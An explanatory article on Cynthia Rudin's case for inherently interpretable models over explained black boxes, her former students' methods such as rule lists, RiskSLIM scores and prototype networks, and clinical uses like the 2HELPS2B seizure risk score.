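# Cynthia Rudin's influence: former students, the distinction between interpretable and explained models, and its uptake in medicine, finance and policy

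## The distinction between interpretable and explained models, and who uses it

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University. Machine learning fits a formula, or model, to past data to predict new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. Many such models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, which can seriously harm someone if they are wrong, should rest on models people can follow, and she and her students build such models. In 2022 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave her its award for work that benefits humanity.

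Her position grew out of a project with Con Edison, New York City's power company, which wanted to know which manholes would catch fire or explode. About 1% of those in Manhattan did so each year, Rudin says in Quanta Magazine's 2023 interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*. The records were messy, with barely readable trouble tickets and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. She first tried a black-box method, which she recalls as "a disaster" in AIhub's 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, because its suggestions for repairs made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the engineers. One model depended on the number of neutral cables. The engineers objected that neutral cables did not belong in it, and they were right, because the database had a flaw. After corrections like this, the simple models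 were much more accurate than the black boxes had been.

The story is Rudin's own and is easy to overinterpret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on one unchanged version of the data, so simplicity did little by itself. The improvement came after engineers read the model, found faults in the data and sent the team back to repair them. A black box fitted to the repaired data might have performed about as well, but the engineers would have had little chance of spotting the faults by looking at a black box.

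### The basic terms

A black box, in Rudin's usage, is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or one whose owner keeps its workings secret. (The second kind may be quite simple inside.) An inherently interpretable model is one that its makers build under constraints suited to its field, so that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem. Given data points z₁, …, zₙ and a family of candidate models, choose the model f that minimises

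(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f),

subject to any hard limits on the model's form. The first term is the average error. The second is a charge for whatever makes a model hard to follow in the field at hand, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up to avoid it. For a table of patient records the penalty might count the leaves of a decision tree. For photographs a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand, so the constraint has to be something else. Rudin and colleagues decline to give a complete list of such constraints, on the ground that nobody could give a complete list of accuracy measures either.

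A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's predictions, produced after training by a separate method that doesn't change the black box. The two standard examples are LIME and SHAP. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near that case. SHAP divides a prediction into contributions from each input, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. A black box together with such explanations is an explained black box. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and most of the dispute is about whether post hoc explanations are faithful.

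### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's central argument in her 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong." Suppose a bank has a black box B and offers a second, simpler model E as the explanation of B. If E matched B's calculation everywhere, the two would be the same model. The bank could discard B and keep E, and since people can understand E, B would have been interpretable all along. So if B is too complicated to follow and E is not, they must differ for some inputs.

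Suppose E agrees with B on 90% of inputs, and a thousand people apply for loans. For a hundred of them, E gives the opposite answer to B, so E's reason cannot be the reason for B's decision. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either. This argument is slightly incomplete, because the bank has both models. It can compare their outputs for each applicant and withdraw the hundred explanations that clash. But it still cannot be sure that the other nine hundred are right, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. At least 10% of the explanations are therefore false, and the true share may be much higher.

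Rudin regards this second gap as the more important one. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could mimic the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear that race was the reason, although race was not an input. She thinks journalists made roughly this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Part of her proposed remedy is to call such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

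The argument applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves predictive models. Other kinds are narrower. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by running the altered application. Rudin objects instead that the smallest change differs from person to person and may depend on circumstances outside the database. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, may be accurate without showing how the classifier got from those parts to its answer. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

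Even a conclusive argument about faithfulness would not settle which model to use. If black boxes predicted far better, a hospital might reasonably accept unreliable explanations to prevent deaths. Rudin's argument therefore also depends on the claim that interpretable models usually do not sacrifice accuracy. She holds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as ages or counts of past offences, after the data has been prepared in the ordinary way. Her theoretical reason is that many datasets have a large Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform close to the best, and a large set probably includes a simple model. For images, where neural networks have a clear lead, she relies on special designs such as prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. She also reports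 that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box. Her work on health, criminal justice, energy and credit gives this claim some weight, but does not prove it for problems she has not worked on.

### Earlier versions and later surveys

Rudin did not invent the distinction. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already divided the field into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) finds much the same split in a 2017 paper by Biran and Cotton, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018), which Rudin cites, also uses it. Interpretable models are far older. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a short history, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) trace them back through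 the rule-based learning of the 1960s to regression modelling more than 200 years ago.

Lipton calls both transparent models and opaque models explained afterwards "interpretable", and breaks transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and parameter has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges. Lipton denies that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough rule list is harder to step through than a compact neural network. Like Rudin, he warns that post hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading. But he also counts it as an advantage that people can interpret an opaque model afterwards without giving up accuracy, and suggests that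 insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care. Rudin added the recommendation to use interpretable models when the stakes are high, and kept the word "interpretable" for transparent models.

Later surveys mostly adopt Rudin's distinction but not her preference for interpretable models. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) separate transparent models from post hoc techniques but classify both as explainable AI, and note that even logistic regression may need post hoc visualisation when the audience is not expert. Rudin and colleagues object to this classification, writing that "Interpretable ML is not a subset of XAI." They also complain that surveys present the two as alternatives without considering whether an interpretable model of equal accuracy exists. Villmann (2022) treats the two as "ante-hoc"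 and "post-hoc" strategies for satisfying regulators. *Interpretable and explainable machine learning*, an overview of methods, emphasises the distinction but acknowledges that neither word has a universal definition. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) come closest to Rudin's framing in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, whose subtitle calls the approach a "contrasting paradigm" to post hoc explainable AI.

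Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows the partial uptake of the distinction most clearly. It covers models such as decision trees in one part and LIME and SHAP in another. The chapter *Methods Overview* cites Rudin's 2019 paper for the warning that LIME and SHAP may be unsuitable for justifying high-stakes decisions. Yet the book concentrates on post hoc methods, and the chapter ends by advising readers to mix approaches because "the lines are blurred". One of the book's examples is also awkward for Rudin's general case against post hoc explanation. In a linear regression, multiplying each input by its coefficient and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives the Shapley values, so a supposedly post hoc method faithfully reproduces the model's own arithmetic. Rudin and colleagues would reply, correctly, that such a model does not need SHAP, but they would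 still be conceding that post hoc methods are not always unfaithful.

The two-way split in these surveys isn't enough to show that their authors learned it from Rudin, since they could all have learned it from Lipton. Molnar's citation of Rudin for the warning is better evidence.

### The same words with other meanings

Counting uses of "interpretable" would be a poor way to measure Rudin's influence, because researchers define the word differently, as Zschech and colleagues show by comparing definitions from thirteen publications. The AI researcher Tim Miller equates interpretability with explainability. Longo and colleagues count building understandable models as "ante-hoc" explainability. Berente and colleagues argue that interpretability depends on the reader, so the same algorithm may be interpretable to one person and opaque to another.

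The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many organisations consult, nearly reverses Rudin's terms. In a report that draws on experimental psychology, NIST (2021) argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements, and Rudin would agree. But its author, David Broniatowski, uses "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, and "interpretation" for a person's ability to relate the output to the system's purpose and to their own goals and values. Rudin expects an accurate account of the mechanism from an interpretable model and thinks an explained black box cannot supply one. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk from October of that year, NIST (2021) likewise ties explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether its output helps them make a meaningful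 decision. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a section of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic of trustworthy systems, so a company that follows this guidance may regularly use both words without knowing Rudin's distinction.

Mechanistic interpretability uses the word in another sense. Researchers in that field take a trained neural network and try to work out what its internal parts compute. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), for example, describes an interface that lets ordinary users glimpse inside a chatbot's network before the chatbot produces a word. *Methods Overview* classes the study of a network's learned features as post hoc, which would make this work what Rudin calls explanation. Unlike LIME, however, these researchers examine the network's own components instead of building a simpler stand-in for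 its outputs, so the argument that such a stand-in must go wrong somewhere does not directly apply. A partial account of a component can be true, but it still leaves most of the calculation unexplained for someone who wants to follow a whole prediction.

Rudin's programme does not yet define interpretability for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had changed her mind about low-stakes uses, where interpretability now seemed worth having too, because models that nobody understands are harder to control and may spread misinformation faster. By August 2026 she was telling AIhub that the field has "no idea" how to make language models interpretable, "because we don't know what interpretability means for them". This follows from her definition, in which the constraints that make a model interpretable come from its field of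 use, since a chatbot answers questions about everything. Her advice to prefer an interpretable model where possible therefore doesn't yet help with tasks that only a language model can do.

### How firm the line is

Rudin describes a spectrum of models, although the slogan suggests only two kinds. The spectrum runs from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models under a light constraint, such as a requirement that predicted risk never fall as a certain variable rises. Rudin and colleagues accordingly distinguish fully from partly interpretable models and usually prefer the former for tabular data. How easy a model is to follow also depends on its size, not just its type. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers typically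 consider interpretable, and to say how a prediction would change if an input changed. They found evidence that accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic and logical operations rose, which gives some experimental support to Lipton's point about long rule lists.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025), from Rudin's own group, refines the distinction further. It considers companies that want to give true reasons for their decisions without letting rivals copy the model. The models it studies are rule sets, which are unordered if-then rules, any one of which triggers the prediction. Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income under $5,000. The company may tell a refused applicant that the reason was "income under $5,000 and age 20 or less". The paper counts an explanation as faithful if it includes every condition of a rule the applicant met, even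 if it adds other conditions the applicant also met. Here, the added age condition hides that the rule applies at every age. The paper's algorithm chooses the added conditions so that the explanation covers as few other refused people as possible.

They tested it and LIME on three credit datasets by treating the explanations as rules and counting how often those rules predicted a refusal when the model did not. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. The new method's rate was necessarily zero on all three, because every explanation contains a complete rule. The LIME figures are more informative because they measure the unfaithfulness derived abstractly in the 2019 argument, and their spread suggests that the problem can be serious on one dataset and modest on another.

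The paper also departs from the 2019 definitions, under which a model was a black box if its owner kept it secret, and a completely faithful explanation would have been the whole model. Here a secret model can still count as interpretable, and "completely faithful" explanations reveal only part of it. The two accounts of faithfulness can be reconciled if the earlier one is about explaining a model everywhere and the later one is about explaining a single decision. On this reading, a reason must come from the model's actual logic, but such a reason can still mislead. The refused 19-year-old applicant might conclude that turning 21 will help, when it will not. The paper proposes attaching a notice that other reasons may exist, but this does not quite solve the problem, because the reason given to the applicant includes an unnecessary condition.

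### Whether people catch more errors with a clear model

Much of the appeal of interpretable models comes from the expectation that people will notice when such a model makes a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 participants and hypotheses stated in advance. Participants recruited online used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. The model was a linear regression with either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

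In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, although participants would on average have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them. The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with prices closer to the national median gave the same result.

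The third and fourth experiments help explain why. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, the disadvantage of clear models disappeared. In the fourth experiment, it returned only among people who weren't warned about odd apartments. The researchers suspect that a display full of coefficients overloads people with information and distracts them from the strange apartment. If so, the harm is real but fairly easy to prevent.

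Rudin's general case for interpretability, which was not a response to this study, rests on a different benefit: "Domain experts can really critique a model when they understand it," she told AIhub, and the criticism lets the team build a better one. The Con Edison engineers were experts judging the model rather than a single prediction, and they could have it changed. The online participants were lay people with a finished model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, other models or other fields might give different results. Their own work also includes an example that supports Rudin. They could design the trap apartment because they had read the coefficients and saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

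The two findings are therefore compatible, but the reply supports interpretable models only as a tool for the people who build and repair them. A doctor or judge with a finished risk score and little time is an expert in the field, but in other respects is closer to the online participants, facing one case and a model that will not change that day. Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". Experiments with doctors and judges are needed to find out whether they make that decision well, and the apartment study is a reason not to assume the answer.

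## What former students built and proved

Rudin's case against black boxes depends on being able to find interpretable models that predict about as well, and the usual methods for finding them were often crude. Panels of experts picked the items in some medical scores, and standard software grew decision trees one split at a time without revising earlier splits. Several of Rudin's doctoral students, first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at Duke, worked on methods that search for a good small model directly. Others tried to explain why such models exist. Some of these students have since done work that doesn't fit easily with her advice.

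### Rule lists and rule sets

Ben Letham was at MIT with Rudin when Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, introduced Bayesian rule lists. A rule list is an ordered chain of if-then rules. Their smallest example estimates a passenger's chance of surviving the Titanic:

1. Adult men: 21%.
2. Otherwise, anyone in third class: 44%.
3. Otherwise, anyone in first class: 96%.
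4. Everyone else: 88%.

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. A girl in third class doesn't fit the first rule but fits the second, so her chance is 44%. A man in first class fits the first rule, so his chance is 21% and his class isn't considered. Each later line therefore has the unwritten condition that no earlier rule applied. The 44% applies only to women and children in third class, not to third class as a whole. This condition is easy to remember in a list of four lines but harder in a list of twenty.

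To build a list, the algorithm first collects the conditions, and short combinations of them, that hold for enough people. It then searches for a good selection and order. A list is more probable if it fits the data and if it satisfies a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that favours short lists with short rules. The algorithm moves, adds or removes one rule at a time and in the long run visits each list in proportion to its probability. Letham and colleagues tested this on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task was to tell whether X had won. The lists contained all eight winning lines and made no mistakes. Two standard tree-growing programs, which could in principle have represented the same answer, were right 90% and 94% of the time.

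A harder test used the records of 12,586 Medicaid patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, of whom 14% had a stroke within a year. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. The single rule list reached 0.756, against 0.721 for CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used. This comparison somewhat favors the rule list, which learned from patients in the same database, whereas experts had designed CHADS₂ earlier. A random forest, which combines many trees, reached 0.774. Averaging over many rule lists gave 0.775, but Letham and colleagues acknowledge that the average is no longer interpretable. Using one readable list therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.02, a small loss.

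Letham later went to Facebook, where his best-known work is on forecasting and on Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing which experiment to run next when experiments are slow or expensive. Little of this is about interpretability in Rudin's sense. Prophet, a forecasting tool that Sean Taylor and Letham described in *Forecasting at Scale* (2017), comes closest. It models trend, seasons and holidays separately so that an analyst who knows the business can adjust each one.

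Tong Wang, another of Rudin's doctoral students at MIT, removed the rule list's dependence on the order of its rules. Wang, Rudin and colleagues presented Bayesian rule sets in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (2017). A rule set predicts "yes" if any one of its rules is satisfied, so a reader can check each rule separately. But it gives only a yes or no, whereas a rule list gives a graded risk. The user sets priors that control the number and length of the rules, which applies Rudin's view that each field should define its own interpretability.

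Rudin's list of publications, *Papers & Code*, includes joint papers with Wang as late as 2024. Wang's own work allows more use of black boxes. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Interpretability with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) starts with a black box already chosen for its accuracy. The method finds rules for the cases where rules do as well, or nearly as well, and leaves the rest to the black box. An organisation that would never give up its black box might accept this. But Rudin's argument was largely about the people whose cases are hardest to decide by rule, and under this method they get no intelligible reason for the decision.

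### Risk scores without rounding

A risk score is a short list of whole-number points that a doctor or parole officer adds up and converts into a probability. Berk Ustun worked on risk scores with Rudin as a doctoral student at MIT. According to the University of California San Diego's profile *Berk Ustun*, he is an assistant professor there and co-founded the lender Petal.

The usual recipe was to fit a logistic regression, whose weights can be any decimals, and round them. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead choose the whole numbers directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

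(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of items with non-zero points),

where sᵢ is person i's total score, including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The points must be whole numbers in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The first term is the average logistic loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened and very high when it is confident and wrong. C₀ sets how much fit the modeller will give up to remove an item. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

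One of the resulting scores estimates whether a mushroom is poisonous. A foul smell adds 5 points, broad gills subtract 3, and an almond smell, an aniseed smell or no smell subtracts 5. A mushroom with broad gills and no smell therefore totals −8, which the score's table converts to a 1.8% risk. With narrow gills it totals −5, and the risk is 26.9%. (The constant here is 4, so the second figure is 1/(1 + e).)

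Rounding weights to whole numbers goes wrong in two ways. Suppose three items have weights of 0.4 each. Someone with all three should have odds about 3.3 times as high as someone with none (e^1.2 ≈ 3.3), but each weight rounds to zero, so none of the items affects the score. In one of Ustun and Rudin's tests, on a bank's telephone marketing, rounding removed every item and every customer got the same prediction. The common remedy is to multiply all the weights before rounding so that the largest becomes 5. This mostly preserves the ranking of people but makes the probabilities wrong. A total of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and multiplying that total by five raises the probability to 99.3%.

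The table gives results for two of the six datasets, with at most five items per score. The two tasks were to predict who earns over $50,000 and who is arrested again after leaving prison. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so lower is better.

| Method | Income: calibration error | Income: AUC | Rearrest: calibration error | Rearrest: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
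| Round the weights | 10.5% | 0.787 | 7.3% | 0.555 |
| Rescale, then round | 19.5% | 0.813 | 24.2% | 0.692 |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust the points, keep the best | 3.1% | 0.854 | 1.4% | 0.676 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.6% | 0.854 | 2.4% | 0.699 |

Direct optimisation does much better than ordinary rounding but only slightly better than the careful rounding in the third row, which Ustun and Rudin devised themselves. On the rearrest data, the careful rounding is better calibrated. Direct optimisation has a clearer advantage when users add their own requirements, as doctors did for a seizure score, because rounding tends to violate them.

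Finding the best score is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Ustun and Rudin approximate the curved loss from below with flat surfaces, which lets a standard solver discard whole regions of possible scores that cannot beat the best one found so far. The solver also gives a bound on how much better any undiscovered score could be. Within 20 minutes it proved its answer optimal on two of the six datasets, but for a spam filter it could not rule out an improvement of up to 27.8% in the objective. When the bound is tight, a hospital whose five-item score performs badly knows that five items are too few, because the search cannot have missed a much better score.

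### Prototype networks and the meaning of "looks like"

Points and rules suit tables of data. For photographs, Chaofan Chen, then a doctoral student at Duke, helped design the prototype network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 200 bird species.

An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a few hundred numbers that describe one patch. A prototype, or stored part, is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² from a prototype to each of the 49 cells and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. It keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a part counts wherever it appears in the picture. Each species has ten prototypes, and the final layer adds up their weighted scores. For one photograph of a red-bellied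 woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head and its wing 4.392 against a stored wing. These and the other weighted scores gave the woodpecker the highest total.

During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a user can see the actual patch that the calculation uses. The model also uses the similarity scores to make its prediction, so the explanation is faithful, which is not guaranteed with a saliency map.

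The design preserved accuracy fairly well. Chen and colleagues built it on six different image networks, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9. Combining three prototype networks brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to some of the best models of the time. It is less clear whether anyone can follow how the combined model reaches its result. One network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species, and the combination has about 6,000 before any pruning. A person can inspect the few strongest matches for one bird, but not the whole calculation.

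The first step has a more serious difficulty. A conventional network produces the numbers in the grid, and nobody can follow how. Two patches count as "similar" if their numbers are close, but they may not look alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally that specially crafted noise could disrupt the matching, and so could artefacts from JPEG compression, the ordinary method for shrinking image files. The network's explanation was still faithful in these cases, since the scores did determine the prediction, but the caption "this looks like that" was misleading because it invites the viewer to assume a human sense of likeness.

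Later researchers have mostly tried to involve people in revising prototypes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods such as ProtoPDebug, which use human feedback to refine prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses prototypes that mix several features. On artificial pictures of birds, its method split one such prototype into two, one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), whose authors include Chen and Rudin, presents a way to prepare many almost equally accurate networks in advance, so that a user who rejects a prototype can switch to a network without it instead of retraining.

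These repairs make bad prototypes easier to remove once someone has noticed them, but they do less to fix the notion of similarity itself. *This looks like what?* (2025) still finds matches that do not look alike to people, and notes that a score does not show whether colour or shape produced it. One test it recommends is to change the colour in the photograph and see whether the prototype still responds. It also calls cosine similarity, a common measure that compares the directions of two lists of numbers, unreliable. Rudin's group evidently has a higher opinion of that measure, judging by the title of its 2026 computer vision conference paper, *Cosine Distance is Almost All You Need*.

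### Why a simple model may be good enough

Semenova, who earned a doctorate at Duke and became an assistant professor at Rutgers University in September 2025, worked on the theory behind Rudin's claim about accuracy. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019), which appeared in 2022 as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr studied the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is at most a tolerance θ above the lowest in that class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

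Semenova and colleagues give a numerical example of Rudin's claim that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Suppose a class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If the simple models were a random sample of 526 from that class, then with 99% probability the simple model that does best on the data would be guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best model in the class. Real simple models are not a random sample, and they call the example artificial. They also prove a version that doesn't assume random sampling. It requires that the loss change smoothly as the model changes and that every complex model have a simple one nearby. Whether the second condition holds depends on the problem.

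They also draw a practical tip from the theory. The ratio is often hard to measure, but if several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large and searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile. The search may still be long, because proving that a good simple model exists does not produce one, and finding the best rule list or whole-number score can be NP-hard. Chudi Zhong, Rudin's former doctoral student, who joined the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2024, works on algorithms that find and store all the models within a set distance of the best.

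Why so many datasets should have large Rashomon sets was still unclear. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose that the cause is noise in the outcomes. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance, for instance on finding a job. Some arithmetic shows one effect of this. Suppose a model has error rate e, and chance flips 25% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on a quarter of the cases it used to get right and still wrong on three quarters of those it used to get wrong, so its expected error is

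0.25(1 − e) + 0.75e = 0.25 + 0.5e.

The errors of two models rise from 10% and 14% to 30% and 32%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2, so with a tolerance of 3 points the weaker model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

Semenova and colleagues emphasise a second effect of noise, which depends on how the analyst responds. Noise makes a model's error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model does well on its training data but worse on new data. An analyst who checks for this will switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in that class are good, because adding depth creates bad trees much faster than good ones. Semenova's team prove this for trees under stated assumptions and find the same pattern for trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

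How far this supports Rudin depends on where the noise comes from. If life itself is unpredictable, the noisy outcome is what a court or bank wants to predict, and the complex model's advantage really is small. But if clerical errors have made a quarter of the records wrong, the better model in the example is still 4 points better at predicting the truth, and the noise has only made that advantage harder to measure. Semenova and colleagues expect real data to contain both kinds of noise.

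The paper concludes that the supposed accuracy advantage of black boxes in high-stakes decisions is a "false premise", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. According to its limitations section, experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than tight theorems do. Most of the analysis concerns yes-or-no outcomes in tabular data, and it gives little reason to expect a simple model for clear photographs, where people agree on the right answer.

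### When good models disagree

Rudin sees having many good models as an opportunity, since users can pick one they understand, but Ustun has studied the problems it can cause. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun say predictive multiplicity occurs when competing models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions for the same people. They measure how severe the conflict can get with integer programming, the kind of optimisation behind Ustun's risk scores. They apply this method to predictions of reoffending and argue that developers should report the result.

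The noise theory makes this worry more pressing. Semenova and colleagues measure disagreement by what they call pattern diversity, which is the average of 2a(1 − a) over everyone, where a is the share of the good models' distinct sets of predictions that are right about a given person. A person's contribution is 0 when all the predictions agree and peaks at 0.5 when they split evenly. When the researchers added noise to 12 datasets, diversity tended to rise, though it barely changed on two. So the noise that helps a simple model perform as well as complex ones may also make more people's results depend on which good model someone happened to choose. Making the model readable does not settle this, because a refused borrower can learn which rule led to the refusal and still fairly ask why the bank did not use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan.

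Ustun also studies recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision, such as a loan refusal, by changing things within their control (savings, for example, but not age). *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) measures recourse for models that add up weighted inputs. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych, Weng and Ustun, 2023) extends the idea to any model. Its method lists the situations a person could reach through permitted actions and runs the model on each. If every result is still a refusal, the person has no recourse.

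This test works on a black box without opening it, so Ustun departs here from Rudin's preference for replacing black boxes. But he does not contradict her argument about faithfulness, because the test, like a counterfactual explanation, establishes only a fact about the model's outputs, though that fact may matter more to a borrower than the model's formula.

The advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model. If the lender refits and gets a different model from the Rashomon set, a borrower who followed the advice could be refused again. Semenova has also worked on this problem, in a 2025 paper on ElliCE, a method that uses Rashomon sets to make recourse robust.

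## Clinical scores and medical imaging

Ustun and Rudin's risk scores are used most widely in medicine. The best-known example, 2HELPS2B, estimates how likely a hospital patient is to have a seizure. People with brain injuries can have seizures that nobody at the bedside notices. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Continuous monitoring is expensive and requires people trained to read the recordings, so hospitals have to choose whom to monitor and for how long.

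### The seizure score

The neurologists Aaron Struck and Brandon Westover first tried to build a seizure risk score by traditional methods but "got stuck", Struck told Kingery (*Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*). They then went to Rudin and Ustun. Struck, Ustun and colleagues built the score with RiskSLIM, which chooses whole-number points directly, and limited the score to at most six items (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

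| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |

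The published risks fit the formula 1/(1 + exp(3 − s)), where s is the total score. If a patient with a brain haemorrhage has had a twitching arm and the EEG shows a repeating pattern on one side, each finding earns a point and the risk is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the pattern also repeats more than twice a second, the total is 3 and the risk is 50%. A patient with none of the findings has a risk of about 5%.

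The 2017 study used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three hospitals. On data not used for fitting, the score had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. A rounded regression under the same limits ranked patients about as well, with an AUC of 0.821, but its calibration error was 8.9%. Without the limits, the regression used 21 variables with decimal weights and reached an AUC of 0.837. The simpler score's AUC was 0.018 lower, a gap about as large as the one between the stroke rule list and a random forest. The researchers did not test a random forest or a neural network, so the gap between the score and the best black box could be larger.

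Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium. The calibration error was 4.0%, meeting their preset target of less than 5%, and the AUC was 0.804. The team was not entirely independent, since Struck, Westover and several of the score's other developers took part. The score underestimated seizure risk in the middle of its range. In both studies, 34% of patients with 2 points had seizures, compared with the predicted 27%.

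The 2020 study also tested the score using only the first hour of EEG and found it almost as well calibrated, with an error of 4.2%. The researchers recommend stopping EEG monitoring after that hour if the score is 0, continuing for 12 hours if it is 1, and for at least 24 hours if it is higher. Patients who scored 0 had a 3.1% chance of a seizure over the next 72 hours. However, the study included only patients whose doctors had ordered long EEGs, which the researchers call its largest potential limitation.

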